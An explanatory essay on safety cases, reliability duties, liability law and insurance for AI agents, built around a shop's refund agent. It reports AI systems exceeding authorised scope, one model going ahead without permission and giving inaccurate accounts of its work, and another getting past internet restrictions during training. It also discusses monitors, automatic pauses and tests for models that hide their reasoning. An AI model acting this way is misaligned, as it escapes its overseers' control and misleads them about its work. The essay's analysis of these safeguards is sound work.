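A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. The shop might claim that its agent can't pay out more than $2,000 in a day. The argument is that all payments go through software that allows at most 20 refunds a day, each up to $100. The evidence is the code, its tests, and proof that the agent has no other route to the bank account.

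The shop might also claim that fewer than one decision in 1,000 is wrong, citing the four-month trial in which the agent's decisions matched the staff's on 3,000 letters. The trial would support this claim only while the model, the harness and the customers' letters stay much the same. When the provider replaces the model, the shop loses that support, but its limit on losses still holds. Writing the case shows the shop which promises depend on the model.

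Doubts also add up. If a claim rests on five others and the shop is 95% sure of each, the chance that all five are true could be as low as 75%.

The best-known failure of the method is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left many hazards unresolved. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She recommended that they try to show that it is unsafe instead.

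#### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

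The documents would cover how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors what it does. A colleague would look for flaws in each case and write a dissent, which the training team would have to answer, according to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. A senior research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist could each veto the run. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a priority alert in time.

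The dissent partly answers Leveson's objection, but everyone with a veto would work for the company that wants the model. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doubts that completing it would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries is that the method relies on enumerating risks. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

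That last suggestion would improve the evidence. If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, a company that counts only the attempts that succeed will record one incident for every 100 attempts, and may learn too late that attempts have become common.

OpenAI has since brought in some outsiders. On 16 November it signed agreements with four assessors, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

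- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

These claims support each other to some extent, since a model that had learned to subvert its developers might still show this in its reasoning. But they share a weakness, because a model that hid its reasoning could also pass the tests and go unnoticed in internal use. Apollo can publish unfavourable findings, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information. Thezvi objects that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

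A developer's safety case also doesn't cover the products other companies build on its model. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) excludes those companies from its definition of a developer. The shop would have to write its own safety case for refunds, using whatever the provider was willing to disclose.

### Reliability as a condition of release

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had reached real organisations' systems during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Some of these models were carrying out their assigned tasks, but on systems where nobody had authorised them to do so. Engineers would call this a failure of containment as well as of the model.

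In late September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests the model went ahead without asking permission, or gave an inaccurate account of what it had done.

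Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less prone to "laziness", meaning it was less likely to reduce its effort when a task became difficult. Persistence helps an agent finish long tasks and raises its score on most benchmarks, but it also makes the agent more likely to look for a way around a restriction. Training a model to be more persistent can therefore make it both more capable and harder to authorise for unsupervised work.

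Mint describes another incident, on 20 September, in which a different OpenAI model got past restrictions on its internet access during training. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half more hours. The simple component in Sha's design can take over, whereas a monitor that can only raise alerts leaves the system running until someone responds. This is presumably why OpenAI's September guidelines include an automatic pause. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

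OpenAI had introduced safety cases by the time it published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. By then it also required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and another before it moved to customers, and had cut frontier training off from the live internet. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November despite their cybersecurity risks. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that both reached the company's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity, and that OpenAI tightened monitoring and filters in response. The shelved model shows that a developer will sometimes give up a release over reliability. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided the result, so customers can't yet treat a release as certification.

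### What the law requires

Most of the legal duties that bear on reliability are recent or haven't started.

| Rule | What it requires | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in high-risk systems, throughout their life | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |
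| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Compensation for certain harm from defective products, including software | Products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| California's frontier AI act | Published plans for managing catastrophic risk, and incident reports, from large developers | January 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits of frontier developers | 2028 |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside auditors | September 2026, voluntary |

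Article 15 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal standard of dependability. Providers must state a high-risk system's accuracy in its instructions, and the system must cope with errors and faults. The law mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. It requires "appropriate" accuracy, which depends on the use, but sets no numerical threshold. European standards bodies were late in writing the technical standards that would define the term more precisely, which was a main reason for postponing the duties, originally due to apply in 2026 and 2027. An ordinary AI agent that handles refunds isn't a high-risk system, so Article 15 wouldn't apply to it.

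The revised directive covers more products. A claimant must show that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can then no longer rely on the model being too opaque for the claimant to explain. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects that arise from updates under their control.

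The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not financial loss alone. It also excludes property and data that people use only for professional purposes. A passenger in the position of Air Canada's customer, or a business whose agent deleted its database, would therefore have to rely on other law. The directive will matter most where software can hurt someone, as in a car or a medical device.

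American frontier laws, such as California's act, address catastrophic or systemic risks, as do the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to meet both California's act and the EU's rules. A provider could comply with all of these laws even if its model decided one refund in 20 wrongly.

The White House accord has no legal force, and a company can withdraw from it without penalty. It may still have had some effect, since OpenAI presents its agreements with outside assessors as part of its commitments under the accord.

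### What insurers will cover

An insurer has to estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be. General insurers have become wary of doing this for AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that excluded AI losses, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use such exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

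An ordinary liability policy may therefore cover a shop for a clerk's mistake but not for the same mistake by an AI agent. Insurers can choose whether to add Verisk's exclusions, so the shop has to check its own policy.

Shared models help explain the caution. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 shops, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $100,000 through its agent. The expected cost is $10 million a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is

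$100,000 × √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $1 million

An insurer with $13 million would almost always have enough to pay the year's claims. If all the shops used one model, and a fault in it hit all of them in one year out of 100, claims would still average $10 million a year, but there would be none in 99 of those years and $1 billion in the other. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could bear a $400 million loss at one company but not an AI agent's mistake that caused 10,000 losses at once.

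Specialist insurers take on narrower risks. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Its policies can pay out if a model's accuracy falls well below its initial level, for instance from 95% to 85%. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, founded around the same time, combines insurance with a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and tests agents against it before certifying them.

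These policies show that insurers can price some failures. If the shop's trial supports an error rate below one in 1,000, the shop can expect at most ten mistakes in a year of 10,000 refunds. At $500 each, those mistakes would cost at most $5,000, and an insurer could add a margin and sell the cover. The shop's payment limits would also make the largest claim predictable.

Open-ended agents are harder to assess. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note that there is often no agreed way to measure how often even a single agent fails. When agents from several organisations interact, failures can also arise that no single organisation's controls can address, so an insurer that inspected one customer's agent would see only part of the risk.

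More data would help insurers estimate losses. *Ensuring AI's trustworthiness* suggests that regulators require transparent incident reports, which engineers could use to calculate the mean time between failures. If 1,000 shops ran an agent for a year and reported 50 serious failures, the mean would be 20 shop-years per failure. But an average over several model versions might not be accurate for any of them, and it wouldn't account for a shared fault that hadn't yet appeared. The exclusions are therefore better evidence that insurers can't estimate these losses than that the losses are large.

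### Do strict duties speed or slow dependable systems?

Strict duties make developers do work that customers may not see. eWeek estimates that OpenAI's new safeguards add 20% to computing costs during development, and it predicts longer waits for new models. A $500,000 audit takes 0.05% of annual revenue at a company that earns $1 billion, but 5% at one that earns $10 million, so heavy requirements may leave customers with fewer providers. Rules can also delay improvements. A hospital that needs new approval for every change may keep using a model with a known fault while it waits for permission to install the repaired one.

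President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American progress and has cited the risk that China will catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The case for strict duties is that a company may invest too little in safety when its customers bear the losses from its mistakes. Suppose a $50,000 safeguard would prevent $1 million of customer losses. If only one loss in 100 leads to a claim, the safeguard saves the company just $10,000 in compensation, so it has no financial reason to install it. If the company has to compensate everyone, installing the safeguard leaves it $950,000 better off. Such liability speeds up the work that makes a system dependable, even if it delays the launch.

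Competition is another reason for common standards, because a company that delays a model alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have proposed standards that would require developers to prove they have adequate safeguards before their models pass set levels of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that these would let cautious companies keep developing models without a competitive disadvantage, though OpenAI leaves open who would enforce them. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has also argued that standards can give developers shared definitions of good evidence. Such definitions would help a buyer who now has to compare two providers' private tests.

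In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sets out principles for legislation, including compulsory risk assessments, independent testing and power for the government to block unsafe models. He also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) quotes him as saying no safety incident prompted the delay.

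Both companies have an interest in rules that they can afford but smaller rivals may not be able to. Some critics consider the proposals too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, who wants to ban AI that people can't control. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, wants laboratories to work with the rigour of nuclear plants and busy airports. But according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, he doesn't think new rules will be enough unless the companies' culture changes. The Nimrod case supports his view, since the required document was produced without the work it was supposed to record.

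If complying with safety rules protected a company from lawsuits, it would have little reason to fix faults that the rules didn't mention. Under Amodei's proposal, companies would remain liable for the harm they cause even if they had met every requirement. They would have to pay for both compliance and compensation, but they would still have a reason to look for faults that regulators hadn't anticipated.

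Nobody can yet judge the effect of these rules from results, because Europe's duties for high-risk systems won't apply until December 2027 and its new liability rules haven't been tested in court. The effect is also likely to differ by use. A duty to prove reliability before release would probably delay a writing assistant for little benefit, since users can see and correct its mistakes. In medicine or aviation, buyers can't judge the product themselves and won't accept it on trust, so a company may be unable to sell it without such a duty.
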